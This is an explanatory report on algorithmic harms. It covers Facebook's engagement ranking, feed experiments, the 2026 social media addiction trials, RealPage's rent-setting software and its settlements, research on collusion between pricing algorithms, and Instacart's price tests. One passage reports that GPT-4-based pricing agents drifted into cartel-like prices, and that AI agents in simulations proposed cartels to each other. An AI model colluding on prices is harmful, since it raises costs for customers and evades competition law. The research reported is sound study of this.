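*Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post investigation, reported that from 2017 Facebook counted each of its five new emoji reactions as five likes when ranking posts, reasoning that choosing an emoji took more effort and showed a stronger response. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

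Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post focused on anger even though "love" and "haha" had received the same boost. The numbers partly support that objection. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points per reaction and one per like, "angry" would have supplied about 2.1 billion points, against 55 billion from "love" and 63 billion from likes, so boosting "angry" probably had little effect on an average feed. The effect would have been much larger for a post in a heated political argument, where angry reactions are common and comments bring in up to 30 points whatever their tone.

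Facebook's staff could not always foresee what their formula would do. The company tried to suppress harmful posts by halving their scores, which worked for an average post with a score of a few hundred. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, high enough to put a post at the top of the feed even after halving.

### Which fixes Facebook adopted

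Staff proposed a series of corrections, and the leaked documents record what happened to them.

| Proposal | Outcome | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Demote posts with disproportionately many angry reactions (April 2019) | Adopted, though the extent is unclear | To limit harmful posts |
| Give less weight to reactions common on toxic posts (2019) | Dropped at the last minute | Caution about treating emotions differently |
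| Reduce the boost for civic and health posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares (spring 2020) | Adopted | Tests showed that false content spread less |
| Extend that reduction to other subjects (April 2020) | No broad launch | Possible loss of MSI |
| Set the angry reaction's weight to zero (September 2020) | Adopted | Users disliked getting angry reactions |
| Put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts (August 2021) | Tests expanded | Downsides outweighed benefits for sensitive topics |

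The April 2020 decision is the best evidence of a commercial motive. After briefing Zuckerberg, Anna Stepanov, who led the team, wrote that he was open to testing the change but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This is a subordinate's note of a meeting, and MSI measures engagement, not revenue. Still, the note records a choice between less harmful content and a metric the company treated as a sign of business health.

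The angry reaction is weaker evidence. When Facebook set its weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity did not change. The company had kept a harmful setting for about three years, though by the end it was adding no measurable engagement. Managers may have feared a loss, but if they had known the result in advance, they would have had no commercial reason to wait. Rolf and colleagues' calculation for YouTube similarly found a large gain in quality with almost no loss of engagement.

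Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, said people would find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had an integrity team to track down such problems. The company also said it was still studying which content gives users bad experiences and reducing the distribution of that content.

### Why engagement can rise while users get less from it

Even a platform that aimed only to make its users happy could wrongly conclude from their engagement that they want more of the same content. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

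In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post, the impulsive self moves straight on to the next one with probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness". Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each post while it remains interested, and it stays interested after each post with probability q. Each post also takes time that the user could spend on something else, which is worth W.

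A visit therefore has two phases. The user looks at 1/(1 − q) posts on average while still interested, then another p/(1 − p) before managing to stop:

Posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value is negative, the reflective self stays off the platform. The table shows the results for v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Feed | Posts viewed | Net value to the user |
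|---|---|---|
| Interest lasts 10 posts, p = 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Better content: interest lasts 14 posts, p = 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish content: interest lasts 10 posts, p = 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Even more moreish: interest lasts 10 posts, p = 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Platforms usually judge a change with an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares a measured result. Here the test would show the same rise, from 10 posts to 14, whether the content had become better or just harder to stop viewing. In the last row, a visit would average 15.7 posts and leave the user worse off by 0.7, so the user quits without warning after a long period of rising engagement.

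Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only the moreishness of its content, engagement peaks exactly where the user's net value reaches zero. The same holds if moreish content is also somewhat more valuable, although engagement and value then rise together at first. This weakens the argument that a profit-seeking platform will look after its users to stop them leaving, because users in the model leave only if the feed is worse for them than no feed.

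The model treats the reflective self's wishes as the person's real preferences, which not everyone would accept. It also assumes that users can estimate how much a visit will be worth to them. People who underestimate how long they will scroll could keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off. Because the platform in the model does not seek profit, the result cannot show that profit causes the problem. Profit still matters, since a company paid for attention has less reason to look for evidence that its users would rather have spent the time elsewhere.

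### What Twitter's ranking selected

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

The results below give the differences between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

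| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's opponents | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | – | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, and it made them a little happier (+0.12). But they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed. Engagement seems to have reflected what users wanted tolerably well in general, but poorly for politics.

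The researchers then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's ranking, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. A version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

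The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and each rated the feed at a single point in time. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

A tweet can briefly anger someone without changing their politics. Researchers have looked for lasting effects by altering people's feeds for days or months and then surveying them.

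The largest of these studies took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, with Meta's cooperation. Andrew Guess and colleagues moved randomly chosen users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more material from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. The change had no detectable effect on their hostility to the other party, their views on issues or their political knowledge.

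A companion experiment removed reshares, which Facebook's data scientists had singled out as a problem. In *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (2023), Guess and colleagues report that people saw less political news without reshares, but that their beliefs and opinions did not measurably change.

Later experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects on attitudes. In 2023 Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Those who switched to the ranked feed became more active and moved towards conservative positions on some issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching from the ranked to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through the ranked feed.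 Neither switch measurably changed hostility between the parties. Ranking for engagement does not by itself explain a shift towards one party, so X's particular users or design may have contributed.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed the feed more directly, using a browser extension during the 2024 campaign to move posts on X up or down if they expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. Over ten days, this shifted participants' feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Their feelings grew warmer when these posts were moved down.

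There is therefore little evidence of a large effect on polarisation, but these experiments do not measure one of the harms that Facebook's own researchers described. If Polish parties posted more negative content to suit the algorithm, users in both arms of an experiment would see it. Milli and colleagues point out that changing some users' feeds does not show how ranking affects what everyone posts.

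Ranking has a clearer effect on how much time people spend on a platform. Twitter's internal tests and the 2020 election study both found that people stayed longer when the feed was ranked. A company that switched to a chronological feed to please its critics would probably lose some of the attention it sells, and its users might see more content from untrustworthy sources.

### The addiction trials

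American courts have focused on compulsive use by children. The lawsuits target the platforms' overall design, including notifications and displays of likes, so the verdicts do not isolate the effect of ranking.

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for the depression and anxiety of a 20-year-old woman, known as Kaley, who had used social media compulsively since she was a small child. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reported that the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reported that the jury decided the companies had designed their platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being.

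Meta responded that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Google said that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported that the trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Both companies appealed in July.

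Kaley's case was a test for thousands of similar claims, but the next cases ended without a verdict. A Florida boy settled with Google, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claims against Meta without payment days before jury selection, according to the Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy not destiny*. In another Los Angeles case, Meta settled during jury selection on October 30, and Snap, the last defendant, settled soon afterwards.

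A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million the day before Kaley's verdict, in a case about child sexual exploitation and mental health. CBS News' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* reported that the jury found the company had made false or misleading statements. Meta's lawyers said the company discloses the risks and works to remove harmful material, but admitted that some gets through. Meta said it would appeal.

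In a federal trial that opened in Oakland, California, on August 18, lawyers for the states argued that Meta put profits above safety. Law360's *'Profits Won'* reports that they told the jury Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to children, while Meta called its safety practices best-in-class. Evidence about motive in these cases includes internal messages, such as one quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, in which an Instagram employee wrote, "We're basically pushers." This shows that someone at the company saw a problem, but not why executives chose a particular design. Stepanov's note about MSI is more informative about executives' reasons because it connects a decision to a reason.

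The federal trial ended in its second week with a proposed settlement of up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Ortutay, Chan and Huamani put the maximum at $18 billion in *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026). Meta maintained that it had always acted reasonably and lawfully, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), a request for the court to approve the deal.

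Under the proposal, Meta would limit users under 18 to two hours a day unless a parent lifted the limit, block overnight use and stop showing them like counts. It would also have to offer them a feed without personalised ranking, and an independent auditor would check that it complied. Personalised ranking would remain the default, and Meta would still make money from attention. *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (Kopp, 2026), a statement from the campaign group Center for Digital Democracy, argues that holding young people's attention is "the business model working as intended".

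The terms also depend on what competing platforms do. If other social media companies accepted similar terms, Meta's daily limit for teenagers would fall from two hours to one, and its overnight block would grow from six hours to nine. A platform that restricts teenagers' use on its own may lose them to a rival, so each company has a reason to wait for the others to act first.

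## Rent-setting software and pricing algorithms that learn to collude

In most markets, competition protects customers because a landlord who charges too much loses tenants to the building next door. Sellers would earn more if they could escape that pressure, so competition law forbids them to agree on prices. Pricing software may let them get the same result without a conventional agreement, either because rivals use the same program or because their separate programs learn to keep prices high.

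### Why landlords gain from not competing

Suppose two neighbouring landlords each have 100 flats and can charge $2,000 or $1,900 a month. The table shows how many flats the first landlord fills and the monthly revenue.

| First landlord's rent | Second landlord charges $2,000 | Second landlord charges $1,900 |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 90 flats, $180,000 | 82 flats, $164,000 |
| $1,900 | 100 flats, $190,000 | 93 flats, $176,700 |

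The first landlord earns more by charging $1,900, whatever the second does. The second faces the same choice, so both cut their rents, and each earns $3,300 a month less than if neither had. Tenants pay $100 less, and six more flats are occupied.

Now suppose both landlords take advice from the same program. If the program is set to maximise each landlord's own revenue, it recommends a rent of $1,900 to both. If it is set to maximise their combined revenue, it recommends $2,000, which earns them $360,000 together, more than any other pair of rents would. The demand forecasts are identical in both cases. Economists call the second objective joint profit maximisation, and it is what a cartel aims for. A cartel also has to make its members stick to the agreed prices, since either landlord could make an extra $10,000 a month by ignoring the advice.

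### How RealPage's software recommended rents

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest seller of rent-setting software for American apartment buildings. Its main programs are AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and the older YieldStar. It also owns Lease Rent Options (LRO), which it bought from a competitor in 2017. The Justice Department's amended complaint (Federal Register, 2025) describes how AIRM and YieldStar worked before a later settlement changed them. RealPage has not admitted the complaint's allegations.

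1. Landlords gave RealPage private data, updated nightly, including the rents tenants actually paid after discounts, the terms of renewals and the number of applications. The two programs covered about 3 million flats, and RealPage's other products gave it access to data on more than 16 million.
2. Every night, the software forecast each building's vacancies and applications, and checked whether leasing was on track.
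3. If it was not, the software recommended a new rent. It could also recommend an increase when leasing was on track but competitors' rents had risen.
4. To decide the size of the change, it estimated how many leases the landlord would gain or lose at each price, partly from competitors' data.
5. It never recommended less than a minimum based on rents at competing buildings, which the complaint calls a "hard floor". The maximum was a "soft ceiling", and recommendations could exceed it.

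The last step most clearly favours the firm, because a tool that only predicted demand would have no obvious reason to limit price cuts more strictly than price rises. Another feature charged more for some lease lengths to spread out lease expiry dates, so that a landlord would not have many empty flats at once. This feature could raise a rent but never lower one. Unlike personalised prices, the rent depended on the flat and the lease rather than the customer.

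The software also made its recommendations easier to accept than to reject. A property manager could approve all the day's recommendations at once, but could reject them only one by one, giving a business reason for each. A RealPage adviser reviewed the reasons and took disagreements to the manager's boss. RealPage encouraged landlords to switch on automatic acceptance, which by default allowed changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week. Landlords who used its advisers agreed to judge the software by revenue growth rather than by how many flats they filled.

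RealPage often told clients that "a rising tide raises all ships". One of its vice presidents said it was better for everybody to succeed than to compete in a way that "keeps the industry down". These statements are unusually direct evidence that the company saw less competition as a benefit of its product, but they do not establish that the program calculated the rent that would maximise landlords' joint profit.

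### Estimates of the effect on rents

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, looked for signs of joint profit maximisation in rents. They identified by hand which management companies had adopted pricing software and when, then matched this information with yearly rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019.

If rent-setting software only helps landlords follow the market, landlords who use it should cut rents faster than others in a recession. Between 2008 and 2010, buildings with the software did charge less and fill more flats than similar buildings without it. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more empty flats, which could reflect either a quicker response to demand or coordination among landlords.

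To separate the two, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how tenants in ten cities choose between buildings. A typical building that raises its rent by 1% loses about 3.3% of its tenants, but if all the buildings in the data raise their rents by 1%, they lose only about 1.3%, because tenants have fewer places to go. A landlord will therefore charge more if it counts tenants who move to a rival as a benefit rather than a loss.

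They then calculated the landlords' costs that would make the observed rents the most profitable, first assuming that each landlord maximised its own profit and then that users of the same program maximised their joint profit. For 2009 to 2017, the second assumption gave more believable costs. The test statistic was 2.93 for users of RealPage's own program and 2.67 for users of LRO, where anything above 1.96 is conventionally significant. They found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. For 2018 and 2019, after RealPage bought LRO, the test for full coordination among all its users was inconclusive.

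The LRO result complicates the argument that pooled private data causes the harm. According to the complaint, LRO's users mostly entered competitors' rents themselves, often from public websites. The test still favoured coordination among them almost as strongly. Either landlords can coordinate without a shared pool of private data, or the test is detecting something else that users of the same program have in common. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithms and say they cannot explain how the coordination arises or judge whether it is legal.

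The White House's Council of Economic Advisers used an earlier version of this research in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). It started from two measures of tenants' response to a 1% rent increase: a 4.79% loss of tenants when a single building raises its rent, and a 1.93% loss when all buildings do. For each metropolitan area, it chose a value between the two based on how many landlords used the software, as the Council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) explains.

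For example, if 20% of flats use the program, the loss is 4.79 − 0.2 × (4.79 − 1.93), or about 4.22%. A landlord's most profitable margin, as a share of the rent, is 1 divided by the loss figure, which gives 1/4.22, or 23.7%, with coordination and 1/4.79, or 20.9%, without. If the coordinated rent is $1,750, the landlord's cost is about $1,335 and the rent without coordination would be about $1,687, so the tenant pays about $63 extra.

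| | Calder-Wang and Kim | Council of Economic Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2023 |
| Extra rent per flat each month | $25 | $70 |
| Extra rent per year, all users | About $1.25 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Is there coordination? | Tested | Assumed, citing earlier research |

Calder-Wang and Kim give their yearly total as $1.5 billion, but $25 a month on 4.2 million flats comes to about $1.25 billion. Their estimate is the more reliable one because they tested for coordination and used data on individual buildings. Both estimates leave out the higher rents that other landlords can charge when their competitors' rents go up, so both could be too low.

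In a PYMNTS article, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol offer a reason why the effect might be small. When buildings are nearly full, a landlord who raises the rent loses few tenants to rivals, because the rivals have little space for them. Coordination between landlords would then remove less competition. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are investigating whether shared information can change rents even if every landlord maximises only its own profit.

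### RealPage's reply

RealPage says its data historically pushed rents down (The Real Deal, 2025). In answers that Calder-Wang and Kim quote, the company said that a building's own supply and demand are "much more important than a competitor's rents", and that it used other landlords' data to estimate how sensitive tenants are to price. The rent cuts of 2008 to 2010 support the claim that the software responds to the market, but far fewer landlords used it then, and the cuts do not rule out coordination at other times.

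The company also points out that landlords can reject its advice. It counts a recommendation as accepted if the final rent is within 1% of it, and landlords accepted only 40–50% of recommendations between January 2017 and June 2023. But the complaint cites wider margins, with nearly 60% of rents within 2.5% of the recommendation and more than 85% within 5%.

Neither side's figures are conclusive. If the recommended rent is $1,750, a landlord could charge $87 less and still be within 5% of it, which would cancel the whole increase in either estimate. But landlords who reject a recommendation may still use it as a starting point. According to the complaint, the feature that spreads out lease expiry dates could use competitors' data even if a landlord rejected every recommendation.

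### The lawsuits and the 2025 settlement

The Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage on August 23, 2024, and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. They alleged that landlords had illegally agreed to share confidential data and align their pricing, and that RealPage had monopolised the market for rent-setting software. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) describe RealPage as an alleged "algorithmic cartel manager".

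The department settled with RealPage on November 24, 2025. Its main terms, from the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), answer particular allegations:

| Alleged practice | Settlement term |
|---|---|
| Recommending rents from competitors' current private data | The software may use only the landlord's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training models on competitors' recent leases | Training data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
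| A hard floor and a soft ceiling | Rents can fall below the floor by the same percentage as they can exceed the ceiling |
| Pressure to accept recommendations | RealPage may not impede rejections, and landlords set their own limits for automatic acceptance |
| Meetings where rival landlords discussed pricing | RealPage may not host discussions of pricing strategy |

RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing in its antitrust settlement with the Justice Department, according to Fortune (2025). A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). It lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four, and an outside monitor will check the software for the first three years.

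The settlement stops the software from using a rival's current rents, but RealPage can still train one model on many landlords' older data, so its clients will keep getting advice from a common source. If the LRO result is right, removing the private data may not end coordination. RealPage's chief executive welcomed the settlement and said the software helps landlords make "informed, independent decisions".

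Several landlords have settled too. A judge approved the Justice Department's agreement with Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager, which also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News. Willow Bridge, another large manager, has its own pricing software. The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), filed in July, would bar that software from pooling private data from buildings with different owners, even if Willow Bridge manages them all.

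In October 2026 another federal judge approved about $360 million in settlements between renters and dozens of landlords, according to Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*. That equals about three and a half months of the extra rent that Calder-Wang and Kim estimate for 2019. Because of these settlements, five attorneys general can seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords but not compensation for residents, as Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reported. Other states were still pursuing RealPage in September and disputed the company's argument that its federal settlement had made their claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

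Some states and cities have passed laws instead of waiting for the courts. In 2024 San Francisco banned rent-setting software that relies on competitors' private data, and Philadelphia and Minneapolis followed with similar bans. In 2025 New York became the first state to prohibit landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms in every industry, but only if firms use them as part of an illegal agreement or coerce others into adopting the recommended price. Colorado's legislature passed a ban in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. RealPage sued the city of Berkeley over its ban, arguing that advice about rents is protected speech.

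### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

RealPage's clients chose a common adviser, but economists have also studied whether separate algorithms, each programmed to maximise only its own firm's profit, can come to set cartel prices without any instruction to cooperate.

Much of this research uses Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table with an entry for every price it could charge in every situation it could face. Each entry, called a Q-value, estimates how much profit will follow, now and later. After each round the algorithm updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

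New estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profit. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old estimate is 5. If the algorithm earns 0.3 this round and its best estimate for the next situation is 5.6, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 5.32), or about 5.09. At first the algorithm often picks prices at random to test them. Over time it does this less and picks the price with the highest estimate more often.

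In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had two such algorithms compete as sellers of similar products. Each algorithm could choose from 15 prices and could see both sellers' prices from the previous round, so its table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. Each unit cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would have charged about 1.92.

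The algorithms settled on prices between the competitive and monopoly levels. On average, they earned about 85% of the extra profit a monopolist would have made over competing sellers. The share fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, so more competitors helped customers but did not restore competitive prices.

High prices alone could mean that the algorithms had failed to learn. To check, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in the next round, and over several rounds both returned to roughly where they had started. The forced cut was almost always unprofitable for the seller that made it. Human cartels use the same kind of retaliation to deter cheating, and it counters the temptation that the two landlords faced. The algorithms could communicate only through their prices.

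### Objections to the simulations

The algorithms took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At one price a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulation first, but would then have to guess how its rivals' software behaves. The market was also far simpler than most real ones, with a constant cost per unit, steady demand and no new competitors.

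The result also depends on how the algorithm learns. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes compared an algorithm that learns only from the price it charged with one that also works out what it would have earned at other prices. The first kept prices high, while the second brought them close to the competitive level. In *Collusion by Mistake* (2024), Ibrahim Abada, Xavier Lambin and Nikolay Tchakarov argue that prices in such simulations are often high because the algorithms experiment too little. If so, better software might lead firms to compete harder, which could reduce the problem.

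*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) shows that prices can end up close to the monopoly level even if neither seller punishes price cuts. One seller uses a standard learning algorithm, and the other chooses the pricing strategy that earns most against it. Both choices are sensible for the firms making them, and a regulator who looked only for punishment would find none.

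### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to the authorities and pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) used sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals, to infer which stations had bought the software. Stations with local problems might be more likely to buy it, so the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to help isolate the software's effect.

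Stations with no nearby competitor did not increase their margins after adopting the software. Where there were two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it, but rose by 28% if both did, according to the 2020 working paper. If margins had risen only because the software judged demand better, the stations without competitors should have gained too. The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted, which suggests that the algorithms took time to learn, though far less time than in the simulations.

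The researchers could not see the algorithms either, so the stations may not have been using anything like Q-learning. Calder-Wang and Kim note that other studies have found price increases from "repricers", programs that follow a fixed rule for responding to a rival's price and typically don't learn. For example, a program that immediately matches every price cut takes away the rival's reason to cut prices.

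### Language models as price-setters

Large language models weaken the objection about slow learning, because they start with general knowledge about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had pairs of agents based on GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, set prices in a market much like the one in Calvano and colleagues' simulation. In each round, an agent received past prices, sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn and chose a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

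Within 300 rounds, the agents were charging well above the competitive price. A small change in the wording of their instructions affected how much they charged. Agents told not to do anything that would undermine profitability set higher prices than agents reminded that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The first group also wrote more in their notes about avoiding price wars, and when the researchers planted such concerns in an agent's notes, it chose higher prices.

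The experiment used a small, stable market and a now outdated model, so its results cannot be used to predict what current models would charge in a real shop. It does show that two firms could give their agents ordinary instructions and get prices that neither had asked for. In other simulations, AI agents running businesses have even proposed cartels to each other.

### What firms can foresee and what the law can reach

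A firm that uses a learning algorithm to set prices knows the algorithm's objective but may not know how the algorithm will pursue it. The prices depend on the rival's software, on both algorithms' random experiments and, if the algorithm is a language model, on the wording of its instructions. Even afterwards, the firm sees only that its profits have risen, which could equally be due to strong demand, and it has little commercial reason to investigate an unexpected rise in profits. RealPage's case is different because the complaint quotes both the company and its clients describing the effect they expected. Tenants, however, could not have known that competing landlords were taking the same advice.

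American law prohibits agreements that restrain competition, but it does not prohibit high prices, or stop rivals from watching each other and separately deciding not to undercut. Two learning algorithms can reach the same prices as a cartel without any conversation, promise or shared adviser that a court could treat as an agreement. Neither New York's law nor California's clearly covers such algorithms, because both laws target software that several firms share.

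Courts have disagreed about what counts as price-fixing even when competitors use the same pricing software. Judges normally treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal without requiring proof of harm. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the judge in the renters' case against RealPage declined to do this because landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly, could reject the recommendations and faced no clear enforcement. The renters would therefore have had to prove that the harm to competition outweighed any benefits. A federal judge in Washington state took the stricter approach in a similar case against Yardi, another software company. In 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software as one another, but by then the case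 no longer involved any pooling of the hotels' confidential data.

Calvano and other economists propose letting competition authorities audit pricing algorithms. An authority could repeat the test from the simulation by forcing one program to cut its price and watching whether the other retaliates. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that a statistical test like theirs, which needs only market data, could help an authority decide when to demand access to the algorithms.

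## Prices and pay set separately for each person

Personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, means charging people different prices for the same thing based on data about them, such as their income or shopping history. A firm can earn more this way if it can tell which customers would accept a higher price. A company that hires workers through an app can similarly look for the lowest pay each worker will work for.

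Suppose a shop sells a shampoo that costs it $2 a bottle. Ana would pay up to $10 and Ben up to $7. If the shop must charge both the same price, it earns the most at $7, making $5 from each. If it has data on both, it can estimate the most each would pay and charge $1 less, in case the estimate is a little high. The table also shows what happens if Ben would pay only $5.

| | Price | Ana gains | Ben gains | Shop earns |
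|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben would pay $7, single price | $7 | $3 | $0 | $10 |
| Ben would pay $7, personalised | Ana $9, Ben $6 | $1 | $1 | $11 |
| Ben would pay $5, single price | $10 | $0 | Does not buy | $8 |
| Ben would pay $5, personalised | Ana $9, Ben $4 | $1 | $1 | $9 |

In the top half, personalised pricing costs Ana $2 and gives $1 each to Ben and the shop. In the bottom half, the best single price is too high for Ben, so personalised pricing makes all three better off. Ana may pay more even if she is no richer than Ben, perhaps because she has no car and cannot easily get to another shop.

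### Demand, random tests and personal data

People often confuse personalised pricing with two other practices:

- Dynamic pricing follows demand. A ride costs more when a concert ends, but everyone who asks for the same ride at that moment gets the same price.
- A randomised price test is an A/B test in which chance decides the price each shopper sees.

A firm can learn what to charge each customer by testing random prices. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra did this with ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website whose customers are businesses with jobs to fill. They showed new customers random prices, trained a model on who signed up, and checked its predictions in a second experiment. Personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price. More than 60% of customers would have paid less than that single price, but customers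 as a whole would have been worse off because the others would have paid so much more.

This is the best numerical evidence that personalised pricing can help many customers. But ZipRecruiter had been charging much less than the most profitable single price, which would have raised its profit by 55% without any personalisation. Some of the customers who "paid less" may therefore have paid more than before the experiment.

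### Instacart's grocery price tests

Instacart, an American grocery delivery and pickup app, bought the price-testing company Eversight in 2022. It advertised that Eversight's software could raise a store's sales by 1% to 3%. On its website, Instacart told retailers that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment" and described the price changes as negligible.

In September 2025, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the testing organisation Consumer Reports and the news outlet More Perfect Union looked for these experiments using volunteer shoppers. They asked the volunteers to add the same 18 to 20 items from the same store to their baskets at the same time and send in screenshots, without buying anything. 437 people took part in five tests, at three Safeway stores and two Target stores, and 193 sent records complete enough to use.

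Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington, D.C., had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Basket totals varied by about 7%, and at a Safeway in Seattle the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

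The researchers found no meaningful link between the prices and shoppers' age, race, gender, income or use of Instacart. Each test had only about 39 people, so they could have missed a small effect, but the result fits Instacart's account that it assigned shoppers to prices at random. Fortune (2025) reported that the company said the tests were neither dynamic nor surveillance pricing. The company also said that retailers set their own prices, that only ten of them ran tests, and that most customers saw the standard price. However, it acknowledged that brands advertising on the app may use behavioural data to decide on discounts.

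Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not set prices on Instacart. Instacart then told the researchers that it copied Target's public prices, added a markup to cover its own costs, and had been testing how large that markup should be.

The investigation's best-known figure is that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. This is roughly 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a household spends on groceries, and 7% is the gap between expensive and cheap baskets. A household would lose that much only if it always got high prices and would otherwise have got low ones. If Instacart reassigned shoppers at random, much of the difference would even out over a year.

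The tests did not raise prices for everyone. In Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price for a box of crackers, so the others may have received a discount from the standard price. At the Target in Ohio, nearly 63% got one of the two lowest totals. The greater cost to shoppers may come later, when a retailer uses the results to raise prices on products that people will keep buying.

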